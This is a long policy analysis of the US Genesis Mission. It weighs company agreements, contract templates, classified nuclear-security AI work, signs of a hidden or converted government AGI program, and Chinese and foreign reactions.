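Companies have offered computing time and models for the Mission, so the government has not had to seize any computers. Their agreements with the Energy Department are important evidence of whether the Mission is a state AGI program, because such a program could consist mostly of contracts with private labs.

### From a list of names to $2.4 billion

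The department named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators at the launch but did not say what each would do. The first formal step came on 18 December 2025, when the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) listed the organizations that had signed memorandums of understanding. These are written statements that two sides intend to work together, and they usually create no binding duties. Each organization either had expressed interest in response to a department request or already had a related project with the department and its laboratories.

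Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the only four of the 24 that are known mainly for training frontier models or belong to a group that trains them on a large scale. Most of the others sell chips, servers, cloud computing or consulting, and two, XPRIZE and DrivenData, run prize competitions. Meta is not on the list, although Argonne's researchers were using its Llama models within months. A government merging the country's AI labs into one project would probably include Meta.

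The memorandums do not appear to be public, but some companies have described them. OpenAI writes in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that its memorandum is meant to "explore opportunities" for further work on AI and advanced computing. Werner (2026) writes in *OpenAI, U.S. Department of Energy Expand AI Collaboration to Accelerate Scientific Research* that it sets up a framework for sharing information, coordinating technical work and developing later projects. OpenAI told FedScoop that its head of science, Kevin Weil, had met department officials because the company wanted more researchers at the laboratories to use frontier models. According to a forum post sharing Reuters' *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech*, Anthropic offered its Claude models and a dedicated team of engineers.

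In February 2026 the department set up a permanent organization for these relationships. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a hub that matches members with partners, promotes funding opportunities and tracks projects. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, manages the consortium through an innovation hub called TechWerx. It expects members to collaborate under "future project agreements", so joining the consortium doesn't commit a company to any particular project.

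By July the consortium had 41 members from industry, nonprofits and philanthropy, along with all 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons plants and sites. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding.

The largest pledges came on 8 October. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. These five pledges total $2 billion, leaving about $400 million from the other six partners. The October total probably includes some of the July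 commitments, because Wilkinson later put all the companies' pledges at about $2.5 billion.

The chip makers Nvidia and AMD pledged three times as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined. Chip makers benefit when scientists write software for their products, whether or not anyone builds AGI. Nvidia is also spreading its $1 billion pledge over five years among university research, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government.

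The department can't spend the $2.4 billion in pledges on training frontier models, although that much money would rent 800 million chip-hours at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, enough for more than three frontier training runs. The pledges come from 11 partners and include AI tools as well as computing, and a credit for asking Claude questions can't pay for training another model. Constantin also points out that nobody has explained how the companies will reserve computing for scientists while selling the same machine time to paying customers.

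### What the companies receive

Little of the Mission's money has visibly gone to frontier companies. The department required large teams to include a private partner when they applied for its $293 million in research funding, and Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 awards. But companies led only 19 of the projects, and their shares can be small. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes a $469,000 award for a power-grid project led by Siemens Energy, which received $120,000, while Los Alamos received $250,000.

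Companies may be hoping for more money later. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, told Host that the companies were making an investment "and then the revenue will flow", although he also said the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. Thoughtworks wanted to join the Mission but was not part of it, so his comment reflects an interested company's view of the opportunity rather than anything officials had promised. The plan is plausible because a laboratory that has built its work around one company's model will find it inconvenient to switch when the free credits run out.

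Companies also gain prestige. The October pledges were part of a White House science summit where the National Medal of Science went to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and xAI founder Elon Musk. In December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reported on an Nvidia blog post that celebrated the Mission's first year and quoted Gil. The post let Nvidia present itself to customers as a partner in a national scientific effort and gave Gil publicity from one of the world's best-known companies.

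The most useful thing a frontier company could get is feedback from laboratory scientists on where its models fail on difficult research, though this is harder to put a dollar value on. If a model repeatedly misreads the output of a fusion simulation, for example, engineers working with the laboratory will notice and can check the next version for the same weakness. They could do this without copying any of the laboratory's data.

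### May companies train general models on federal data?

An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *White House Orders AI for Science*, summarized the Mission as a plan to "share U.S. data and resources with top AI companies". Whether this would help them build AGI depends partly on whether they are allowed to train their own models on that data.

The order did not settle what each side gets. As printed in the Federal Register, it directed Wright to develop standard agreements for using data and sharing models. It also directed him to set policies on trade secrets and on who would own, license and commercialize inventions made under the Mission, including those from AI-directed experiments.

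The most detailed public terms are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of contract templates posted in July for teams that won research awards. An "other transaction" is a federal agreement that gives officials more freedom to write its terms than a grant, loan or ordinary purchase does. The templates show what the department considers normal, though teams can negotiate changes. They don't cover the memorandums or the pledged credits.

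What each side gets depends on the company's role. Under the sample data agreement, a company that only supplies a model may not train its next model on what scientists type into it. A team may use a company's cloud service to analyze unpublished measurements only if all sides have approved the service and it has controls that stop the provider from keeping the data or training on them.

The terms are looser for a company that joins the project as a member. It may use the project's datasets, test suites and models for the project itself and "internal, non-commercial R&D", but must coordinate with the other members before distributing or commercializing these resources. Training a general model for sale would probably count as commercialization, but a company could argue that an early experiment on such a model was internal research. The template does not settle this question, which is the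 clearest gap in the public terms.

When a team publishes its data, any company can generally train on them, subject to the license. One version of the laboratory agreement calls for the team to release its data, model and weights under an open-source license, so Chinese companies could use them too. The templates forbid giving nonpublic data to entities controlled from China and several other countries without the department's approval, and extend the restriction to all foreign-controlled entities for two years after a project ends. But both rules exempt open releases to the general public, which a government trying to keep the ingredients of AGI from its rivals would not want.

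The department can also share data. The open version of the data terms gives the department "unlimited rights" in everything a team delivers, including the right to let others use it for any purpose. The department could therefore legally pass a collection of teams' datasets to a frontier company for training. The proprietary version lets a team keep its data confidential for a fixed period, which is five years in the sample data agreement.

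The companies' own models have much stronger protection. The templates treat a model a company built before the project as background material. Other members may use it only for the project, under a license the company can revoke, and they need a separate license to keep using it afterward.

Fine-tuning complicates ownership because the result contains both sides' work. If a laboratory adapts a company's model to fusion data, under one option in the template the laboratory owns the new weights but can use them only as the original model's license allows. The two sides could also own the weights jointly, or the laboratory could own the architecture and training code while the company owns the task-specific weights. None of these options gives the government ownership of the original model.

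### Is the government just a customer?

On one reading of these agreements, the government is a customer. It gets access to the companies' models and some help from their engineers, while the companies keep their weights, staff and research plans. The public terms fit this reading well, and they would make it hard to run a program like the Manhattan Project. Either side can end a research award on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The department's technical representative can't make a team do work outside the agreed scope, and both sides must sign any significant change.

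The suppliers are giving the government billions of dollars' worth of products that customers normally pay for. Software companies often give students and researchers free access in the hope that they will become paying customers, and Sengupta's comment suggests that some companies see the Mission the same way. A credit also costs the company less than its face value if the price includes a profit or the computers would otherwise be idle.

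A stronger objection is that the government can pressure companies in ways that no contract mentions. Hours before the October summit, where Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was a guest of honor, the administration suspended Microsoft from a program that lets employers sponsor foreign staff for permanent residency. The administration alleged fraud and also suspended several other companies. Constantin reports no connection with the Mission. But a company that depends on the government for visas, permits and export licenses might agree to an informal request that it could legally refuse.

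That makes the voluntary wording of the agreements weaker evidence than it first appears. Still, pressuring a company to join a science program is very different from controlling its training runs. If officials were choosing what OpenAI trained next, its engineers would have to change their plans and move chips between projects. Many of them would know about it, and some would probably tell people outside the company.

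### Does the Mission subsidize the companies' race?

The other reading is that the Mission strengthens the companies' existing race to AGI. The government would then not need its own program. It could supply data, expert advice and a large group of prestigious users, and let private investors pay for the frontier models.

This is compatible with the first reading, because a customer can strengthen its supplier. NASA did this when it bought cargo flights from SpaceX, whose rockets later served many other customers. But NASA's payments were a large part of SpaceX's income when the company was small, whereas most of the visible support in the Mission goes from the companies to the government.

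The subsidy would therefore have to come mainly from data and expertise. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 laboratory scientists each spent 100 hours a year writing research tasks and grading models' answers, and that their time cost $200 an hour. The companies would receive expert work costing $20 million a year, about 3 percent of the estimated $650 million cost of one frontier training run. The work could be worth more than it cost, but companies can hire many such experts themselves, so the Mission would only save them some time and money.

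Much of what the laboratories could provide would also do little to advance AGI. A dataset of alloy measurements, for example, would mostly help a model with alloys. The department has requested more general research tasks, but those are for Genesis-Science-1, whose weights will be available to every company.

The subsidy reading is probably right that the Mission helps frontier AI companies build more general models, but the effect looks small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were openly competing to build such models before the Mission existed, and would almost certainly continue if Congress ended it. Helping companies is not the same as directing them, so this support doesn't make the Mission a state AGI program.

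### Which contract terms would show government direction?

An agreement that let the government direct frontier training would need unusual terms. The table compares some of them with the July 2026 templates.

| Term that would suggest direction | What the templates provide |
|---|---|
| Payment for progress in general capability | Payment for curated data and for a model with agreed functions, to be used in science and energy technology |
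| Federal control over the size or schedule of a frontier training run | Agreed deadlines and data for each project, with no target for training compute |
| Government custody of a company's main model | A revocable license to use existing models for the project |
| A ban on leaving the program | Exit by either side on 30 days' notice |
| Classified work on general models | Unclassified research, with no access to classified information |

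The purpose of the template milestone agreement includes developing "self-improving AI models", a phrase that could alarm a reader. It matches the wording of Section 50404 of the 2025 tax and spending law, which the agreement cites several times. The department doesn't pay for self-improvement as such. A team has to deliver curated data and then a model trained on them, and no milestone requires that model to design its successor.

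The agreement leaves the model's required performance blank for each team to fill in with the department. A normal entry for a fusion project would be "predicts plasma instability 50 milliseconds in advance", while "outperforms leading models on general reasoning" would suggest that the project aimed at general AI. The completed agreements do not appear to be public. Even if one of them contained the second entry, the award would be far too small to pay for training a frontier model, because the department planned to give each large team between $6 million and $15 million over three years.

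The sample data agreement also has a few safety rules. Teams have to test a model before release if it could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The rules don't include a limit on how far AI may speed up AI research, which is one of the precautions Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government AGI project.

The templates are only weak evidence about frontier training, though. The department wrote them for a single call for research proposals, open to companies, universities and national laboratories. A government directing frontier training would probably use separate agreements. Classified use of the companies' models would also need separate agreements, because the templates exclude it. The memorandums with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and the contracts for Solstice and the pledged computing would be much better evidence, but the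 department does not appear to have published any of them.

Some of this information should be in Wright's first yearly report to the president, which was due by 24 November 2026, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

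## Could an AGI program be hidden in the national security work, or grow out of the Mission?

Some of the Mission's work is classified, so outsiders can't inspect everything it does. Anyone who makes the secrecy claim has to assume that the AGI program is part of that classified work or of some other secret project. The conversion claim could be true without any secret project now, but it depends partly on what a later government could do with the Mission's classified systems.

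### What the security work is for

The United States has not set off a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992. NNSA instead checks its weapons by simulating them on supercomputers, testing parts in laboratories and studying how materials such as plutonium age. Designing a new part and proving that it is reliable can take years. The Mission's security work is mostly meant to shorten that time.

The government's current list, *Genesis Mission: National Science & Technology Challenges*, includes nine challenges, out of 33, in the category of protecting the nation from emerging threats. Six of these concern nuclear weapons or nuclear materials. In one, AI agents would set up simulations, plan tests and sort the results for the engineers who design weapon parts, cutting development from years to months. In another, an automated process would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass the best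 ones to scientists. NNSA also wants to trace nuclear material to its source faster, so that an attacker could not stay anonymous. The other three cover biological threats, the software behind critical infrastructure, and spacecraft.

Aires Tide, the test vehicle that NNSA dropped over Utah, is an early result of this work. NNSA says its engineers developed the vehicle seven times faster than they could have with traditional manufacturing. They used two of the agency's supercomputers, Venado at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore.

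The public can read about these goals but not about the weapon designs or test data behind them. The security work therefore shares compartmented secrecy with an AGI program, but weapons work would be secret anyway.

Two of the challenges come closer to general AI. In one, NNSA wants foundation models that combine intelligence reports, satellite images and sensor readings to detect a country secretly developing nuclear weapons. In the other, agents would work out what a piece of software does and whether it is safe, choosing or writing their own analysis tools. Like URSA, the Los Alamos research agent, these agents could probably help with AI research too, but the challenge is to check software, not train models.

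Much of the weapons laboratories' work for the Mission is civilian. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories would lead 13 of the projects announced in July, in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

The Defense Department joined the Mission the same month. According to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), the department was on track to commit more than $200 million for fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for the following year. The second figure is nearly three times what the Senate's draft would let the Energy Department spend on the Mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he was particularly interested in quantum computing and digital twins. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion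 for the Genesis Mission* (2026) also gives the department a role in drug discovery, industrial biology and the design of weapon parts.

None of this requires AGI, but the department does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $1.3 billion. If Congress provides the money, it will be one of the largest sums in the Mission, and outsiders will have little idea how the Pentagon is spending it.

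### Company models on classified networks

Los Alamos was running a general AI model on a classified network before the Mission existed. In August 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, NNSA (2025) announced that the lab's Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine. NNSA's examples of their work include studying how plutonium ages and making sure safeguards against biological threats work.

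This is less like an AGI program than it sounds. OpenAI had already trained o3 and was selling access to it. Los Alamos put the finished model on a secure machine so that scientists could ask it about matters they could not type into ChatGPT. Nvidia's Ian Buck called Venado "a frontier AI factory" in the same announcement, but its 2,560 main AI chips are far too few to train a frontier model. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, a 2026 frontier training run would take about 31 years on Venado.

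In June 2026, NNSA opened a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, a category of classified nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). It will host the agency's first Mission work and connect laboratories and factories around the country. NNSA calls it the first cloud system authorized to process such data across the agency. The system matters mainly for the conversion claim, because a later government could use it for other secret AI work without starting from scratch.

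Intelligence and defense agencies are making similar arrangements outside the Mission. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would run its cloud inside data centers approved for secret intelligence work.

The government's dealings with Anthropic suggest that it depends on companies for its most capable models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June 2026 his department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements for Claude. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports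 that parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to an advanced Anthropic model because of the dispute.

A government with a secret frontier model would have had less need to look for replacements. But it might have withheld that model from most of its staff, so the episode is only moderate evidence against a hidden program.

### What traces would a hidden program leave?

Congress can fund a large program without revealing its purpose. During the Second World War, it paid for the Manhattan Project through vaguely worded items in the Army's budget, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Congress still approves large classified budgets. It provided about $106 billion for intelligence in fiscal 2024 and made public little more than the totals. One frontier training run, at the $650 million estimated earlier, would cost about 0.6 percent of that.

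Chips are somewhat harder to hide. Finishing a 2026 frontier training run in 90 days would take about 130,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so an order of that size could go unnoticed among the purchases of large cloud companies. But the chips would use about 260 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 200,000 homes. The site would need transformers, cooling equipment and a power connection that a utility would have to plan well in advance. Outside analysts already use satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of large data centers.

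The government could avoid new construction by using a classified machine it already owns. El Capitan, its largest, has about 44,000 AMD chips. A frontier training run on it would still take nearly two years, and Lawrence Livermore would have to give up the weapons simulations that NNSA bought the machine for.

A secret project can also be detected when researchers drop out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a bomb. Such silence would be weaker evidence now, because frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. But it would still attract attention if senior researchers suddenly left several companies.

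No trace of a hidden AGI program had come to light by early December 2026. Reporting on the Mission had not identified a huge data center with no known owner or purpose, or a group of leading researchers who had left for secret government work. The classified projects described publicly involve running models that companies had already trained.

This evidence is incomplete, because officials don't always volunteer information. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) is based on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. The lawsuit shows that important agreements can stay out of public view for a long time, but also that they leave paperwork journalists can sometimes get.

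A secret program inside a private company would be the hardest to detect. If federal officials secretly directed a training run at OpenAI or Google, its use of chips and electricity would look like ordinary business. Employees might reveal it, and Anthropic's refusal suggests that at least some companies would resist, but the public evidence can't rule it out. Such a program would have little to do with the Mission. The company would already have the chips, the staff and a plausible reason for its data centers, so officials wouldn't need hundreds of science projects as cover.

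A small classified team could also adapt a company's model to weapons data without leaving a visible trace. NNSA has good reasons to do this and may well be doing it. Such work would not be an AGI program in the sense used here, because nobody would be training a frontier general model.

### Why missing evidence can't count as proof

The lack of evidence makes a hidden program less likely, even though someone who believes in one might reply that a well-hidden program would leave none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 2 percent probability that such a program exists and thinks outsiders would have had a 70 percent chance of noticing it by now. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.6 percent.

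If the program were so well hidden that outsiders could never notice it, they would find nothing whether or not it existed, so finding nothing would leave the probability at 2 percent. Finding no evidence can lower the probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

People who treat missing evidence as proof usually treat classified contracts and secret computers as proof too, so no observation could count against their claim. They could make it testable by saying how large the program is and what outsiders should see by a certain date. For example, they could claim that NNSA will be training a general model on more than 100,000 chips by the end of 2027. That would probably be false if the known sites were too small by then and no unexplained new site had appeared.

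### From a uranium committee to an Army project

The conversion claim has a precedent. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium, after Albert Einstein warned him in a letter that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The committee's first $6,000 bought materials for experiments by Fermi and his colleagues. Progress was slow for more than a year, partly because American scientists weren't sure anyone could build a bomb small enough to use.

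British research made an atomic bomb look practical. In July 1941, scientists on Britain's MAUD Committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb, and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt approved a larger American effort that October. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and Congress gave the president sweeping war powers and enormous military budgets. In June 1942, Roosevelt approved a plan for the Army to build the factories for about $85 million, more than 14,000 times the American Uranium Committee's first budget. General Groves took charge in September.

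Some of this could happen again. If an AI system began to make its own successors much more capable, or if US intelligence learned that China was close to AGI, officials might become as determined as Roosevelt's advisers were in 1941. The Mission's small budget would then be a poor guide to what the government would spend two years later.

The parallel is weaker on the program's purpose. The uranium committee was looking into a possible weapon from its first meeting, so the effort only had to grow, whereas the Mission would have to grow and change its goal. The government also had to create an atomic industry because no company was building atomic bombs in 1939. By 2026 private companies had most of the chips and researchers that an AGI program would need, so a president who wanted AGI quickly would probably go to them first.

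In 1942, the Army created a new organization and took over the scientists' work, so Roosevelt did not simply enlarge the uranium committee. A future AGI program might begin the same way, as a new office that borrowed staff and computers from the Mission.

The example is also famous because it is unusual. Many small government research programs stay small or close, and few people remember them. Gil told Wilkinson that the Mission is "a decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Few people who expected AGI within a few years would plan a race to it that way.

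### What conversion would need

Trump could not turn the Mission into an AGI program by signing another order. Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority. The Mission's existing order, as published in the Federal Register, reflects this limit by using the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, in passages on the Platform's first demonstration, agency research, prizes and fellowships.

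A president who wanted control over AI companies would probably start with the Defense Production Act. This Korean War law gives priority to government orders and lets officials allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, make loans and purchases to expand production, and demand information from companies. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes Biden's use of the act on AI developers. Trump revoked the order behind that use in January 2025.

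*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by expanding the definition of national defense. A president would therefore have plenty of precedents for calling AI computing a defense need.

But the act's powers have limits. Under federal rules, a company can reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. A cloud company that rents chips to the public could hardly use this exception. But a frontier company could argue that it sells access to its own models and doesn't train new ones to a customer's design. The act once let the president take private property for defense, but that power lapsed in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

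The courts can stop a president who goes further. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress. A president who took over a frontier company would face the same argument, and the company's investors could afford to press it in court.

The table sets out what conversion would need and how outsiders might notice that it had begun.

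| Requirement | Position in early December 2026 | Sign that conversion had begun |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The Senate's draft would allow the Energy Department about $467.8 million for the Mission | A request for billions of dollars to train general models, or a large unexplained rise in classified spending |
| Legal authority over companies | Company agreements with the Mission are voluntary | A DX rating for AI chips, a federal order to train a particular model, or a new law |
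| Reserved computing | No public sign that anyone has reserved a large federal machine for a general model | Scientists lose access to Solstice or El Capitan for months without a technical reason |
| A new mandate | The Mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to scientific discovery | An order, law or new challenge that makes general capability or automated AI research a goal |
| Researchers | Mostly laboratory and university scientists | Senior members of several frontier training teams move to government posts or a secure site |

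A DX rating would be ambiguous because the military might want the chips for missile defense. Losing access to one supercomputer could also have many explanations. A new mandate for general AI would be much stronger evidence if a large supercomputer were reserved in the same year, because officials would have stated the goal and set aside the means to reach it.

The Mission would help with some of these requirements. It has an approved classified cloud, security-cleared staff who know how to use frontier models, and standard contracts with companies, and it may eventually have Solstice. Together these might save a new program some months. But the program would still need experienced frontier researchers and legal authority over the companies, which would be much harder to get.

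Outside the Mission, officials are putting more direct pressure on AI companies. Michael, who also belongs to Trump's "Super Intelligence" task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a federal framework for AI models, still unpublished in October, as a "de facto" licensing system.

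Officials who can block or punish a company could use those powers to back up a request that it train a model for the government, though the powers themselves are not clear evidence of a race. If a state AGI program emerges, it is more likely to come from such pressure from the White House or the Pentagon than from the Energy Department's science projects.

Security rules for the companies would be another early sign, since the designs for an AGI program all but require them. As late as 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging the government, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the security of frontier companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government could take their advice without wanting to build AGI. It would look more like conversion if officials also began deciding what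 the companies trained.

The order requires Wright's yearly report to include any new legal authorities he thinks the Mission needs. If he asked for power over private computers or models, the report might not be made public, but Congress would probably have to debate the request before he could get it. The White House's budget for fiscal 2028, normally due in early 2027, will also show whether the administration is still asking for shared scientific computers or has started asking for something much larger.

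## How do China and other governments read the Mission?

An American AGI program would probably worry China more than it would any other country, so Chinese specialists have a strong reason to look for one. They also have no stake in the Mission's budget or reputation. But they write under political constraints, so it matters whether an interpretation comes from the government, a state-linked institute or a private writer.

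### Chinese officials and state media

China's government does not appear to have commented publicly on the Mission, but its foreign ministry has answered questions on related subjects. On 14 September 2026, a reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American AI companies that had called China's AI a threat. Guo replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, state broadcaster). The question came after Amodei, Altman and Musk called on AI companies to slow down (Wu and Cao, 2026, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Xinhua news agency).

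Later that month another reporter asked why American officials were saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The ministry replied that the two countries' presidents had discussed AI in depth when they met, according to the Beijing News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The ministry treated the new term as a question of wording.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's silence on the Mission is weak evidence, because its spokespeople mostly comment on what reporters ask about. They can be blunt about American AI projects they consider threatening. In March 2026 a reporter asked about Pentagon plans to use AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

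Two months later, the presidents met in Beijing and agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. The agreement shows that the order had not ended cooperation, but Beijing may still have been worried about American intentions, since rivals in an arms race sometimes negotiate too.

Chinese state media covered the Mission as science policy with a competitive motive. A Global Times article, Ni (2025), *集结联邦科学资源,谋求人工智能优势,特朗普下令启动“创世纪任务”*, reported that the administration wanted to keep its lead in the AI race. It also repeated Wright's explanation from the launch-day press call that private companies were concentrating on language, business and consumer services, and that the Mission would turn those efforts toward science and engineering. Much of the rest of the article was about American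 complaints over electricity prices and the influence of technology companies.

In July 2026 the newspaper China Science Daily covered the Mission's first awards as ordinary research funding. Its report, Wang (2026), *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布*, says first-phase teams receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and that Oak Ridge's director expects only about one in ten to win second-phase funding.

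### Analysts at state-linked institutes

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is a Beijing think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Two weeks after the order, Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cybersecurity, published an assessment in English, *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025). It argues that the order, which names no country, is "clearly aimed at challenges from China". In Li's view, Washington had realized that restricting chip exports and relying on big technology companies were not enough, and that it also needed AI for science.

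Li rejects the Manhattan Project comparison as "little more than a political rallying point". The wartime project solved a specific engineering problem, whereas AI for science depends on continual improvements in data, algorithms and computing across many fields. Li also doubts the Mission can succeed, citing cuts to federal research, an aging power grid and the difficulty of getting agencies, universities and companies to share data. The article was written for foreign readers, so it may differ from what the institute tells China's leaders.

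Other scholars take the comparison more seriously. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao et al., 2026), from an AI governance center at Fudan University, calls the Mission a "nationwide mobilization" on the scale of Apollo and the Manhattan Project. But it describes the goal as changing how research works, with AI as "the core engine of scientific discovery".

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the Tsinghua collection, comes closest among Chinese commentators to reading the Mission as an AGI program. Lu argues that the United States is following a "model-centered" path to AGI, in which a few large companies do the technical work and the government supports them with plans, research money and infrastructure. Lu lists the order as a step on this path, but describes the Mission as using the general abilities of frontier models to speed up discoveries in energy, materials,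 climate and biology. In this account, the Mission uses general models that the companies build.

Being on Lu's list also means less than it seems to, because the list starts with the Obama administration's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which said general AI was at least decades away and should have little influence on current policy.

Chinese researchers do call an American project an AGI effort when they think it is one. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, Li and Yang (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote that Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025, was meant to speed up the development of AGI. If the Mission had looked like an open race to AGI, some Chinese specialists would probably have described it that way too. These few articles are a small part of what Chinese specialists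 have written, but they are modest evidence against the open-race claim. They provide almost no evidence about whether a secret program exists, because an analyst who had evidence of one would be unlikely to publish it.

### Private commentary

Private Chinese writers have mostly treated the Mission as research infrastructure. In August 2026 the business site Huxiu carried *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article by the WeChat commentary account Xinzhi Guanchasuo. The headline calls the Mission the Manhattan Project of the AI age, but Xinzhi Guanchasuo thinks the United States is trying to build the world's fastest system for making scientific discoveries, not to train a bigger chatbot.

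The article's main example is Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to use AI in designing, building and running a nuclear reactor. The project has $60 million in federal money and more than $200 million in contributions from industry. The article presents it as the clearest example of the Mission's central idea, that scientists and AI will design systems together.

The same month, DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) presented Genesis-Science-1 as a sign that the American strategy on AI for science had reached the implementation stage. Genesis-Science-1 is the closest thing the Mission has to a general model of its own, so one might expect a Chinese technology outlet looking for an AGI program to have found one there.

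### China's own programs

China was already running similar programs when Trump signed the order. Its science ministry started one in March 2023, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released ScienceOne, a foundation model for research, in July 2025. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, put science first among the areas in its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Ma Siwei (2025), a newsletter writer who compared the two countries' efforts soon after the order, also mentioned OmniScientist, a research agent designed for laboratories and major national projects. Ma asked whether so much research fraud, bureaucracy and censorship would keep China's approach from competing in the long run, but noted that Washington was cutting its own research budgets.

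China's AI policy has largely continued in the same direction since the order. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for AI to change how scientists do research, but the Communist Party's leaders had adopted that goal in October 2025, a month before the order. Lu traces later policies, including a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing, to a framework from 2017. Beijing does not appear to have cited the Mission as a reason for any of them, though Chinese officials could still have used it privately to argue for larger budgets.

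Lu also says that China's strategy documents do not name AGI. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded with state backing in 2020, openly aims at AGI. Judged by stated aims, this institute is closer to a state AGI program than the Mission is, although it has chosen not to pursue very large language models. In another article, CSET accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but argues that the country "has by no means de-emphasized" AGI.

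### Would a secret race have foreign partners?

Japan has treated the Mission as a scientific program that it can join. In 2024, Argonne and RIKEN, Japan's largest public research institute, agreed to work together on AI for science. In January 2026, they signed an agreement with Fujitsu and Nvidia in support of the Mission. The European Union launched a comparable effort three weeks before Trump signed the order. Its pilot program, RAISE, pools computing, data and researchers for AI in science.

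Foreign partners don't rule out a secret race, although every additional laboratory is another place where information could leak. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. The kind of work the partners do matters more than their presence. Cooperation on scientific computing doesn't require the United States to share frontier model weights or training methods, so it reveals little about whether a separate secret program exists.

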